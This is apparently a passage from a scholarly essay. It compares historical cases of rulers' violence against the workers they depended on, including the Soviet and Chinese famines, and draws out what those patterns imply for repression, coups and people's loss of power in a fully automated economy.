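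## What the cases have in common, checked against two famines

Like Assad, the rulers in all nine cases needed somebody's work or armed service, yet their violence ranged from arresting strikers to exterminating whole populations. The table compares the cases, with separate rows for groups in very different positions within the same case.

| Case | Whom the elite needed, and for what | Could it replace them cheaply? | Could they leave? | Could they organise? | What else did the rulers want? | What violence followed? |
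|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil states | Migrants in the Gulf, for most work | Yes | Often only by going home | Strikers risked deportation | Citizens' loyalty | Deportation, coercive work rules |
| Mass killing since 1945 | Darfur's farmers, for a little tax | Yes, with newcomers | Many fled | Yes, as armed rebels | Victory over the rebels | Mass killing, expulsion |
| Plantation slavery | Enslaved people in Jamaica, for sugar | Yes, until 1807 | Rarely | Revolts, which soldiers crushed | White control | Floggings, executions, deaths from overwork |
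| Serfdom after plague | Estonian serfs, for farm work | No | No | Rarely with success | Grain to sell | More forced labour |
| Colonial conquest: Congo | Villagers, for rubber | Yes, one at a time | Hardly | Little, against armed sentries | Quick profit | Hostage-taking, killing, hunger |
| Colonial conquest: South West Africa | Herero, for settlers' farms | Partly, from the north | A few escaped | Revolted and lost | Land and, for the general, annihilation | Extermination order, then deadly camps |
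| Colonial conquest: Queensland | Aboriginal people, as shepherds | Not easily | Onto less and less land | Fought until their numbers fell | Land | Police massacres, probably fewer killings on stations that let people in |
| American South | Black workers, for cotton | Less easily as people left | Yes, at some risk | Little after losing the vote | White supremacy | Lynching, which later fell, and more imprisonment |
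| Nazi Germany: Soviet prisoners | For war work | Yes at first, later not | No | Hardly | Food and land in the east | Mass starvation, then a lower death rate |
| Nazi Germany: Polish Jews | For war work | Not the skilled | Hardly | A few revolts | To murder every Jew | Extermination |
| Apartheid | Black workers, for mines, farms and factories | Miners yes, skilled workers no | Pass laws restricted it | Yes, increasingly from 1973 | White rule | Shootings, removals and mass arrests, then negotiation |
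| Tunisia, 2011 | Soldiers and police, to protect the president | No | Yes, by changing sides | Enough to mutiny | To stay in power | Police shootings until the president fled |
| Bahrain, 2011 | Citizens, for about one job in six | Mostly, with foreigners | Not a factor | Yes, but strikers lost their jobs | To keep the monarchy | Killings, torture, mass arrests |

Elites' need for labour predicts little on its own about how they treat people. The Congo's rubber companies and Jamaica's planters depended almost completely on labour and worked people to death. Gulf rulers hardly need their citizens' labour, but treat them better than they treat the migrants who do most of the work.

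Elites that depended on workers were more restrained when those workers were hard to replace, could leave, or could act together. More Jamaican infants survived once planters could no longer buy captives from Africa. Lynching fell in cotton counties as Black workers left, and South African business leaders began to want a settlement after years of strikes and unrest. Elites usually relied on force when the workers they needed had none of these advantages.

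These advantages did not all protect people from the same things. When workers were hard to replace, elites had a reason to keep them alive, but this also gave Estonian lords a reason to demand more work from the serfs who had survived the plague. Workers gained some freedom mainly by leaving or organising, and only while the elite could not stop them.

Rulers' other aims could outweigh their need for labour. Himmler had skilled Jewish workers killed even though German factories wanted them, and the Khmer Rouge killed much of the population it depended on. Other things besides need also restrained violence, since Australian cattle owners did not kill the stockmen they stopped employing.

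Any pattern will fit the cases that suggested it, so it needs testing on others. The Soviet Union in 1932–33 and China in 1959–61 are hard cases for the claim that rulers protect people whose labour they need, because both governments relied largely on peasants, yet millions of peasants died. Where, when and why they died is more useful evidence than the death toll alone.

### The Soviet famine of 1932 to 1933

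From late 1929 Stalin's government forced peasants into collective farms and took their grain to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery. Agriculture made up about 40 per cent of the economy in 1928. Planners meant the grain quotas to leave peasants enough food to work productively, the restraint that the protective claim predicts. That restraint failed, and about seven million people died, roughly 40 per cent of them in Ukraine.

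The Ukrainian harvest fell from 23.2 million tons in 1930 to 9.1 million in 1932. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024) calculated in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* that this was still enough to feed everyone in Ukraine. People in the countryside each needed about 0.78 kilograms of grain a day. They would have had 1.01 kilograms if the government had taken nothing, and 0.79 if it had taken only enough to feed Ukraine's cities equally well. The government left them 0.5 kilograms. The other republics had enough grain without Ukraine's.

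Nobody recorded famine deaths by ethnicity, so Markevich and colleagues compared 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus before, during and after the famine. Provinces with larger harvests did not have fewer deaths. With the same harvest per head and the same share of people in towns, an entirely Ukrainian province would have had an estimated 51 more deaths per 1,000 people than a province with no Ukrainians. The normal death rate was about 21 per 1,000. The pattern also held among districts within provinces and among Ukrainians living in Russia. Other minorities did not suffer in the same way, and areas with many Ukrainians had not done worse in the famine of 1892.

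The government took a larger share of the harvest from Ukrainian areas. The estimated difference between an all-Ukrainian province and one with no Ukrainians is 18 percentage points, and Markevich and colleagues attribute about half of the extra deaths to it. They estimate that famine deaths in Ukraine would have been 92 per cent lower if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as others. But that percentage applies to the 1.5 million famine deaths their model predicts for Ukraine, while estimates of the actual number run from 2.6 to 3.9 million. The exact share of deaths due to bias is therefore uncertain, though the evidence of bias is strong.

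Ukrainians' importance to the state seems to have made them less safe. The link between ethnicity and death was strongest in the areas that mattered most for grain. Markevich and colleagues suggest that the government wanted to control the peasants it relied on most, and that Ukrainians had resisted collective farming more strongly than others. Their evidence on resistance is weaker because it compares only ten provinces with nine.

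Soviet peasants could resist and leave until the government stopped them. *Stalin's and Mao's Famines* (Graziosi 2016) describes open resistance that forced Stalin into a partial retreat in March 1930. The government had already begun deporting better-off peasants, who it feared would lead revolts, and had deported almost 2.5 million people by 1933. Nearly ten million peasants moved to the cities between 1930 and 1932. Late in 1932 the government introduced internal passports for city dwellers only, and in January 1933 it closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop peasants from fleeing. Deaths peaked in the following months.

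This sequence fits the idea that people are safer when they can leave, but food would have run out before the summer harvest anyway. Death rates were 2.5 to 3.6 percentage points lower on the Russian side of the Ukrainian border, which Markevich and colleagues take as a sign that the travel ban caused deaths. The difference disappears once they account for the smaller share of Ukrainians in the Russian districts, so it is weak evidence about the ban itself.

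### Did Soviet leaders think they could spare the peasants?

One explanation for the failure of restraint is that the countryside had more workers than it needed. Ellman, in *The Role of Leadership Perceptions and of Intent in the Soviet Famine*, argues that the starvation of peasants therefore did not reduce output, and even helped the state by leaving fewer people to feed. He also argues that starvation was cheaper than deportation, which took trains, horses and building materials. Early in 1933, Soviet leaders discussed deporting as many as three million people, but they approved a plan for one million and deported about 268,000. In a follow-up article, *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited*, Ellman suggests that starvation was a cheap substitute for the cancelled deportations.

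If Ellman is right, Ukrainian peasants were as expendable as the miners after the road opened. However, his evidence for a surplus of workers comes from a later economic history, not from anything Soviet leaders wrote. Grain production in heavily Ukrainian areas stayed lower than elsewhere for four years, so the state may have lost something through the deaths. Production had recovered by 1936, though the rural population had not recovered even by 1939. The government had sent those areas extra tractors, which partly replaced the dead, but this doesn't show whether it had counted on being able to replace them.

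Other evidence suggests that leaders wanted more work from the survivors. In March 1933 Stanislav Kosior, the head of the Communist Party in Ukraine, reported to Stalin that hunger had not yet taught many collective farmers good sense, citing their poor preparations for sowing. The next month, according to a report from the Dnepropetrovsk region, farmers were working far more willingly because they now understood that bad work led to hunger. The rubber companies in the Congo had also used fear to make people work. But seizing a village's grain also weakens the people who must sow the next crop, and peasants left with too little in 1931 had eaten seed they needed for 1932. Olson's settled bandit would have avoided taking so much that future harvests suffered.

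Stalin's letters give a political motive. In August 1932 he warned that Moscow could "lose Ukraine", and in May 1933 he told the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that grain growers were waging a quiet war against the Soviet government. Ellman treats such statements as circumstantial evidence that Stalin used hunger as a weapon, though he accepts that deliberate starvation may have caused only a small part of the deaths. Penner (1998) notes that historians who think the famine was deliberate disagree about whether it was meant to subdue nationalism, improve work habits or force people into collective farms.

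The historians Robert Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft think the famine was unintended, and blame two bad harvests and the rush to industrialise. They note that the government cut its grain quotas and sent some relief, but they still call Stalin's policy "ruthless and brutal" in *Stalin and the Soviet famine of 1932-33*. Bad weather cannot explain why Ukrainians died at higher rates where harvests were similar, but Markevich and colleagues do not show that the government planned mass death. The government may have planned to leave Ukrainians less food, then refused to relent when the harvest failed.

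### China's famine of 1959 to 1961

China's government depended on its peasants even more. About 80 per cent of the population worked in agriculture, and the Communist Party had come to power with rural support. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise quickly. It put peasants into huge communes and moved many of them off the land. Between 16.5 million and 45 million people died over the next three years, mostly in the countryside.

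Rural China had enough food on average. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) calculated in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961* that the countryside kept about 2,330 calories per person a day from the 1959 harvest after the government took its share. They estimated that people needed about 800 to survive and about 1,870 for heavy work and healthy children. Official figures may overstate harvests, but the government would have had to take 73 per cent of the 1959 crop to push the average below survival level, and it reported taking 24 per cent.

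People starved because the grain that remained was so unevenly distributed. Unusually for a famine, deaths rose more in provinces that grew more grain per head. Meng and colleagues blame the government for basing its quotas on harvests from two or more years earlier and not adjusting them when a crop failed. In their invented example, three regions, A, B and a city, each need 100 tons of food. Four years in five, A grows 250 tons and B grows 170. In the fifth year both lose a fifth of their crop. The government wants each region to have 134 tons on average, so it takes 106 tons from A and 29 from B every year.

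| | Grown | Taken | Left | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, normal year | 250 | 106 | 144 | 100 |
| B, normal year | 170 | 29 | 141 | 100 |
| A, bad year | 200 | 106 | 94 | 100 |
| B, bad year | 136 | 29 | 107 | 100 |

In the bad year the country grows 336 tons, enough for all three regions, but people in the more productive region starve. Meng and colleagues estimate that such quotas caused 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths. They also suggested that the Soviet famine might have worked the same way. But Markevich, Qian and colleagues later found that Soviet deaths did not depend on the size of the harvest once they allowed for ethnicity.

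### Mistakes and politics

Bad information therefore explains more of the famine in China than in the Soviet Union. China had few statisticians, and a purge in 1957 removed many of them. Local officials exaggerated some harvests and understated others, so the central government distrusted their reports. According to *Comparing the Soviet and Chinese Famines*, peasants who complained of hunger in 1957 became politically suspect, and officials treated their claims of grain shortages as false. Punishing people for reporting hunger can leave a government unaware that it is starving workers it would rather keep.

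Ignorance was only part of the reason. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap at a party conference in July 1959, Mao took this as a threat to his leadership, attacked Peng and renewed the campaign. Graziosi argues that Mao already knew enough to be responsible for the deaths that followed, although he did not set out to starve people as Stalin did in Ukraine. China also exported 4.7 million tons of grain in 1959, enough to keep about 57 million people alive for a year at the survival ration that Meng and colleagues use.

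The government moved workers from farms into industry as if the farms could spare them, and changed its mind once harvests had collapsed. In the summer of 1960 it began sending people back to their villages to rebuild the farm workforce. It restored families' private plots that November and sent large amounts of grain to the countryside in 1961. Its need for labour helped to change policy, but only after most of the victims had died. The deaths fell hardest on old people and young children, which might be because an elite that needed workers fed prime-age adults first, but the old and the very young are also the weakest in any famine.

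The evidence on leaving and organising is mixed. More than thirty million Chinese peasants moved to the cities between 1957 and 1960, but most villagers still had to live on whatever their commune gave them, and the government later expelled millions of the newcomers. Graziosi finds much less open resistance in China than in the Soviet Union, which may have made it easier for the government to continue.

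Both famines fit the expectation that rulers coerce the workers they need when those workers can neither leave nor organise. In Ukraine, Soviet leaders' political aims turned hardship into mass death. In China, mistakes about harvests and Mao's fight to keep his authority caused much of the damage, and there was no plan to kill the peasants. None of the nine cases involves a government starving so many of its workers largely through error.

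### Limits of the historical evidence

Researchers have written most about places that became notorious for violence. Such cases can show that rulers' need for workers or taxpayers sometimes fails to prevent atrocities, but not how often it prevents them. A ruler who decided against a massacre to avoid losing taxpayers might leave no record of the decision. Governor Leutwein's objection to exterminating the Herero is on record because a general was trying to exterminate them.

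The labels in the table also depend on hindsight. A year before the Durban strikes, an observer could easily have judged the city's factory workers unable to organise. Several conditions changed at once, too. Germany treated Soviet prisoners less brutally when they became harder to replace, but by then it had also begun to lose the war.

Hardly any study measures dependence directly. Researchers use oil income, cotton acreage, land per household or plague deaths as proxies, and each can affect violence in ways unrelated to dependence. Neither famine study estimated how much output the state lost with each peasant who died, so the argument about surplus labour remains unsettled.

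Records of violence are also uneven. Markevich and colleagues left out Kazakhstan, where 1 to 1.5 million people died, because it has no reliable death figures for those years. China still restricts access to its central archives, whereas historians can read much of the Soviet record. Elites also tend to count the people they own or tax. Jamaican estates listed births and deaths and Estonian officials listed labour dues, but nobody counted the Herero accurately before the war. Killings of people no elite needed are therefore more likely to be missing from the record, which could make need look less protective than it was.

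## What the evidence implies for a fully automated economy

In a fully automated economy, machines would do all the work needed for production, administration and armed force. No such economy has existed, so the historical evidence can only show which restraints on past rulers came from their need for people.

Existing economies are a long way from full automation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts labour's share of American output at around 60 per cent and says it has hardly changed for over a century. A narrower measure, employees' pay and benefits, comes to about half of gross domestic income, partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn. By either measure, American businesses and government still depend heavily on workers.

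### The intelligence curse

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI would do to every country what oil has done to some.

- Governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten the powerful by voting or revolting.
- Governments that live on oil or minerals invest less in their people, because they don't need their taxes.
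- AI that can do any job would give governments and companies an income that doesn't depend on workers.
- They would then have no economic reason to employ, educate or support most people.

The historical cases only partly support the idea that the powerful invest in people they need. Drago and Laine give the example of a Silicon Valley engineer, whose employer offers a high salary and free meals because she could join a competitor. The Congo's rubber companies needed their gatherers just as much, but took their relatives hostage. Among the workers they needed, the powerful invested mainly in those who could leave or organise.

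The comparison with oil is also weaker than it looks, even apart from the dispute over whether the resource curse exists. Drago and Laine themselves quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource rents per head. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog think oil rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as most Gulf monarchies did. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, groups Oman and Saudi Arabia with countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, but Oman's record contradicts this.

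Drago and Laine doubt that a ruler's fear of unrest would protect people for long in an automated state. A ruler who paid his people to keep the peace could go back to repressing them, and AI surveillance and cheap drones would leave him with less to fear. They also expect AI revenue to last longer than oil revenue. Governments tended to become more democratic after their oil output peaked, but AI does not depend on a reserve that runs out. An oil state, unlike an automated one, also still has to employ officials and soldiers.

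People disagree about whether AI will replace workers so completely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of the debate, contrasts optimists who doubt it with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who have suggested that demand for human labour will disappear. Optimists can point to the tractor, which eliminated many farm jobs without leaving most people idle. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and let people move to more complex ones, whereas AI could compete with them at nearly all mental work. Drago and Laine add that a preference for human workers may not save human jobs. Parents may want human teachers, but a government with no use for educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

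The evidence suggests watching where governments get their money. Company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If AI raised the share from company taxes towards those levels, governments would depend less on their citizens' earnings.

Other critics accept these incentives but expect different dangers to arrive first, such as an AI-enabled coup or AI systems that nobody can control. This affects which danger deserves more attention, but it doesn't make the economic argument wrong. A coup would also be easier against a population that could no longer strike.

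### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power even if nobody set out to take it. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need human work to function. If AI replaced that work, people would have less money to spend, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent them. Companies that gained from replacing workers could also spend some of the profit lobbying for laws that favoured doing so.

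In the milder outcome they describe, people grow richer but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities. The worse outcome would revive an old motive for violence, since settlers in Queensland and North America attacked people mainly to take their land.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that because even the worst regimes of the past relied on people, those people kept some influence, and regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually fell. The historical cases give this only limited support. British planters kept slavery going in Jamaica for almost 180 years. Foreign armies, not their own starving workers, overthrew the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. China's government did change course in 1960 partly because it needed farm workers, but by then millions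 had died.

Von Knebel thinks that people elites no longer need face irrelevance, which is harder to fight than exploitation. But he gives two reasons they might not be helpless. A ruler might still provide basic services to secure his power, as the Gulf monarchies do, and such autocracies could be unusually stable because their people would support them. And if cheap autonomous weapons spread beyond governments, rulers would have a new reason to appease the public, though terrorists could get the same weapons.

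### When owners prefer repression to sharing

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models when a government acting for the owners of capital would share income with workers and when it would repress them. In the model, either machines or workers can do any task, and more automation gives owners a larger share of income. A small group of workers then gets the chance to revolt. Each of them has to guess how strong the government is and how many others will join. Those who join give up their wages, and if enough join, they take the income from capital.

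If joining a revolt costs nothing except that wage, the chance that the government survives is

(1/*t*) × (workers' income ÷ owners' income),

where *t* measures how much rebels stand to gain by winning. If *t* is 2, the government has a 75 per cent chance of surviving when workers earn 60 per cent of all income, but only 33 per cent when they earn 40 per cent. A single firm barely changes this risk by buying machines, so it ignores it. Firms therefore automate more than owners as a group would want under threat of revolt.

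The government can limit automation, fund public services through taxes, or use repression. Workers lose the services if they revolt, which discourages them from revolting. But as wages fall, workers have less to lose and more to gain from revolting, so the government has to spend more on services. Repression costs a fixed share of output however little workers earn.

The table applies these formulas to an economy with an output of 100, where *t* is 3.25, workers value each unit of public services at four units of wages, and there is a 5 per cent chance of a successful revolt under repression. Acemoglu and colleagues use the same values in one illustration, where repression costs 65 per cent of output.

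| Workers' wages | Tax rate if the government redistributes | Chance of a successful revolt if it redistributes | Owners' expected income if it redistributes | If it represses at a cost of 65 | If it represses at a cost of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 46% | 12% | 33 | 5 | 24 |
| 15 | 48% | 28% | 32 | 19 | 38 |
| 0 | 50% | 38% | 31 | 33 | 52 |

If repression costs 65, owners gain more from sharing than from repression until machines do nearly all the work. If it costs 45, they prefer repression once wages fall to about a fifth of output. The table keeps output constant, but in the full model the government also chooses how much to automate, and it automates more when it represses.

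Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that, as capital accumulates, such a government will eventually turn to repression unless the threat of revolt is weak and therefore cheap to buy off. With repression at 65, owners would go on sharing for ever only if *t* were about 3 or less. New kinds of work for people would not change this result, because machines could also do the new tasks and the government would automate the same proportion of them.

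They also consider a democracy in which workers are the majority and set taxes as high as they can. Owners who can organise a coup will prefer one once enough capital has accumulated, provided that taxes are high and repression is cheap. In a fully automated economy where repression cost 20 per cent of output and failed one time in twenty, owners would prefer a coup to paying more than 24 per cent in tax.

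The conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that the government represents only owners, that owners agree with one another, and that repression nearly always works if someone pays for it. But in South Africa, business leaders came to prefer a settlement because years of repression had failed to end the unrest. Acemoglu and colleagues' historical examples are also mixed. Mexico repressed miners who feared losing their jobs to machines, the United States found ways to compensate coal miners after strikes in 1902 and 1943, and Brazil combined some repression with redistribution when landless people protested in the 1990s. Acemoglu and colleagues call for systematic evidence on how automation affects politics.

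The model leaves out strikes, which were the main power that South African miners and factory workers had. Its potential rebels are such a small fraction of the workforce that their absence hardly affects output, and wages matter only because rebels give them up. If the model included strikes, repression would be less attractive while owners still needed workers, and the shift towards repression as machines replaced workers would probably be sharper.

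### The mass-killing model when nobody produces anything

The model of mass killing that Esteban and colleagues developed can also describe an economy without workers. The steps below are an extrapolation from their condition for violence, and their data cannot test it. The extrapolation assumes that

- machines produce a rent *R* every year, however many people are alive;
- the ruler cares only about his group's income;
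- killing costs him nothing except the victims' output, because nobody resists, flees or punishes him.

If output per worker is zero, every term for output disappears from their condition. With *d* again standing for the cost of a war and *δ* for today's value of an income of 1 next year, the ruler gains by killing the weaker group if

*R* > (1 − *δ*)*d*.

With a war cost of 50 and *δ* of 0.9, as in the earlier example, the threshold falls to 5. It was 49 when each worker produced 1. The size of the ruling group also stops mattering, because the victims' deaths no longer reduce output.

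This low threshold depends on the weaker group still being able to win a revolt. If its chance of winning is *p*, the ruler has to offer it

*p* × [*R*/(1 − *δ*) − *d*]

to keep the peace. With a rent of 40 and a 40 per cent chance of winning, that comes to 140, and the ruler could save all of it by killing the group. If automated police cut the chance to 1 per cent, he would save only 3.5. If the group had no chance at all, he would gain nothing by killing it, but he would have no reason to pay it either. Its members would survive only if they could feed themselves or somebody chose to support them.

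Suppose now that the law entitles the group, which is 40 per cent of the population, to 40 per cent of the rent. That is 16 a year, worth 160 today. If the ruler can ignore the law, he will, and he has no need to kill anyone. If the courts can make him pay but nobody can stop him from killing, he gains 160 by killing the people he owes, as he did under the treaty in the earlier example.

A ruler's incentive to kill also depends on what people are guaranteed. Suppose machines produce 1,000 a year and keeping a person alive costs 0.1 a year. Supporting 40 people would cost 4 a year, a present value of 40, so even a modest cost of killing, such as foreign sanctions, would make murder unprofitable. Guaranteeing them 40 per cent of output would cost 400 a year, a present value of 4,000, and give the ruler a much stronger motive to kill them. But people who received only enough to live on would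 have little to defend themselves with if he changed his mind.

Real rulers also have motives other than economic gain. A ruler with moral scruples might support people who cost more than they produce, and Himmler had Jewish workers killed even though Germany needed their labour.

### The Swing riots

In 1830, English farm workers were losing only one task to machines, threshing corn by hand, but that task kept many of them employed through the winter. In late August, labourers in Kent began to smash the threshing machines that farmers were buying. The riots spread across southern and eastern England, where crowds also burned barns and demanded higher wages. Threatening letters went out in the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Caprettini and Voth that links the riots to threshing machines.

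The government tried almost 2,000 people, hanged 19 and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Many farmers raised wages or put their machines away, at least for a time.

Earl Grey became prime minister that November, while the riots continued, and in 1832 Parliament widened the vote. Grey is supposed to have said that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Von Knebel quotes the remark but doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason elites gave up power. He notes that countries with many armed citizens have not been noticeably more democratic.

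The Reform Act mostly gave the vote to better-off men, and most farm labourers did not get it until 1884. In 1834, Parliament made poor relief harsher. The government had punished the labourers and made concessions mainly to other people, whereas in Acemoglu and colleagues' model a government has no reason to combine repression with redistribution. The riots show that people can win something by threatening property, but farmers still needed these labourers for the harvest.

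### How full automation would differ from the past

Much of the worst violence in the historical cases was used to force people to work, including hostage-taking in the Congo, flogging in Jamaica and arrests under South Africa's pass laws. If machines did everything, no elite would have that motive, which is the most hopeful implication of the historical evidence.

Keeping people alive might also become very cheap. German officials in Poland chose to starve Jews partly to save grain, and Stalin's government took food from peasants to feed the cities and pay for machinery. Rulers with plenty of food would have less reason to do either. But this depends on who gets the land and energy, because a company that wanted farmland for data centres or solar panels would have a reason to remove the people living there.

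Automated police and soldiers would make repression easier. Hume noted that an emperor had to keep his guards content, and Ben Ali fled when he could no longer count on his. Estorff moved prisoners off Shark Island because he refused to make his officers hangmen. Machines built to obey would not refuse orders out of conscience or because they had relatives in the crowd. A ruler might still fear whoever could take control of the machines, but that could be a handful of people, and satisfying them would do nothing for the rest of the population.

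People would also lose the power to strike, and might have nowhere better to go. Black Southerners could escape partly because Northern factories were hiring them. If every economy were automated, no employer abroad would want migrants, although some countries would probably automate later than others. People without jobs could still disrupt production, as militants in the Niger Delta did when they interrupted the flow of oil and were paid to stop, but automated guards would make that harder.

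Partial automation may be more dangerous for some workers than full automation. While owners still needed some people, the unemployed would compete for the remaining jobs, making each worker easier to replace. Owners could then have a reason to coerce workers but little reason to look after any particular one, as in Jamaica before 1807. But hunger might make force unnecessary, as it may have done for Georgia's planters after the boll weevil.

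### Substitutes for the power of labour

Most people depend on work for their income, so Drago and Laine suggest a public fund that would hold stakes in highly automated companies and pay part of its returns directly to citizens. Norway's oil fund, worth more than $300,000 per person, shows that a government can save resource income on this scale. Drago and Laine also want to spread AI tools that make people more productive, so that many can acquire property before their labour loses its value. Wide ownership would weaken the conflict that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, because most people would lose capital income in a revolt and few would gain from a government that served only the largest owners.

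Ownership is still only a legal claim. The Herero owned cattle and land until the colonial government took them. A government could confiscate shares in an AI company more easily than cattle, because it could cancel the shares in a database without sending anyone to collect them.

Another proposal is to give people rights that a government cannot easily repeal, such as a constitutional right to have their basic needs met. Rights like these already help people whose work nobody needs, including South African pensioners, who can also vote. *Position* argues for taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to do so. If the tax money went to people with no other income, they would depend on future governments to keep paying. Heavy taxes might also give owners a reason to support a coup.

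Human control of armed force could reduce that danger by making repression expensive and unreliable. If repression cost 40 per cent of output and failed one time in five, owners in a fully automated economy would prefer a coup only if taxes exceeded 52 per cent, compared with 24 per cent in the earlier example. A country could require people to approve any use of force, recruit those people from the whole population, and divide control over the weapons between institutions that do not answer to the same person.

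A rule that a human must give the order achieves little if the ruler picks the human. Bahrain recruited police and soldiers abroad, and Rwanda's leaders found enough killers among thugs and prisoners. A democracy that kept human soldiers might also fear defeat by a country that had replaced them, and Von Knebel expects autocracies to have fewer reservations about autonomous weapons.

Wide ownership, rights and control of force depend on one another. Courts cannot protect shares or pensions if the police ignore their rulings, and soldiers who could refuse an order may obey it if they have no other income. People would have to secure all three while they could still strike and their governments still needed their taxes. South African workers, for example, won the vote while they could still stop the mines. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some ways to slow or prevent the loss of human influence,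 but think nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.
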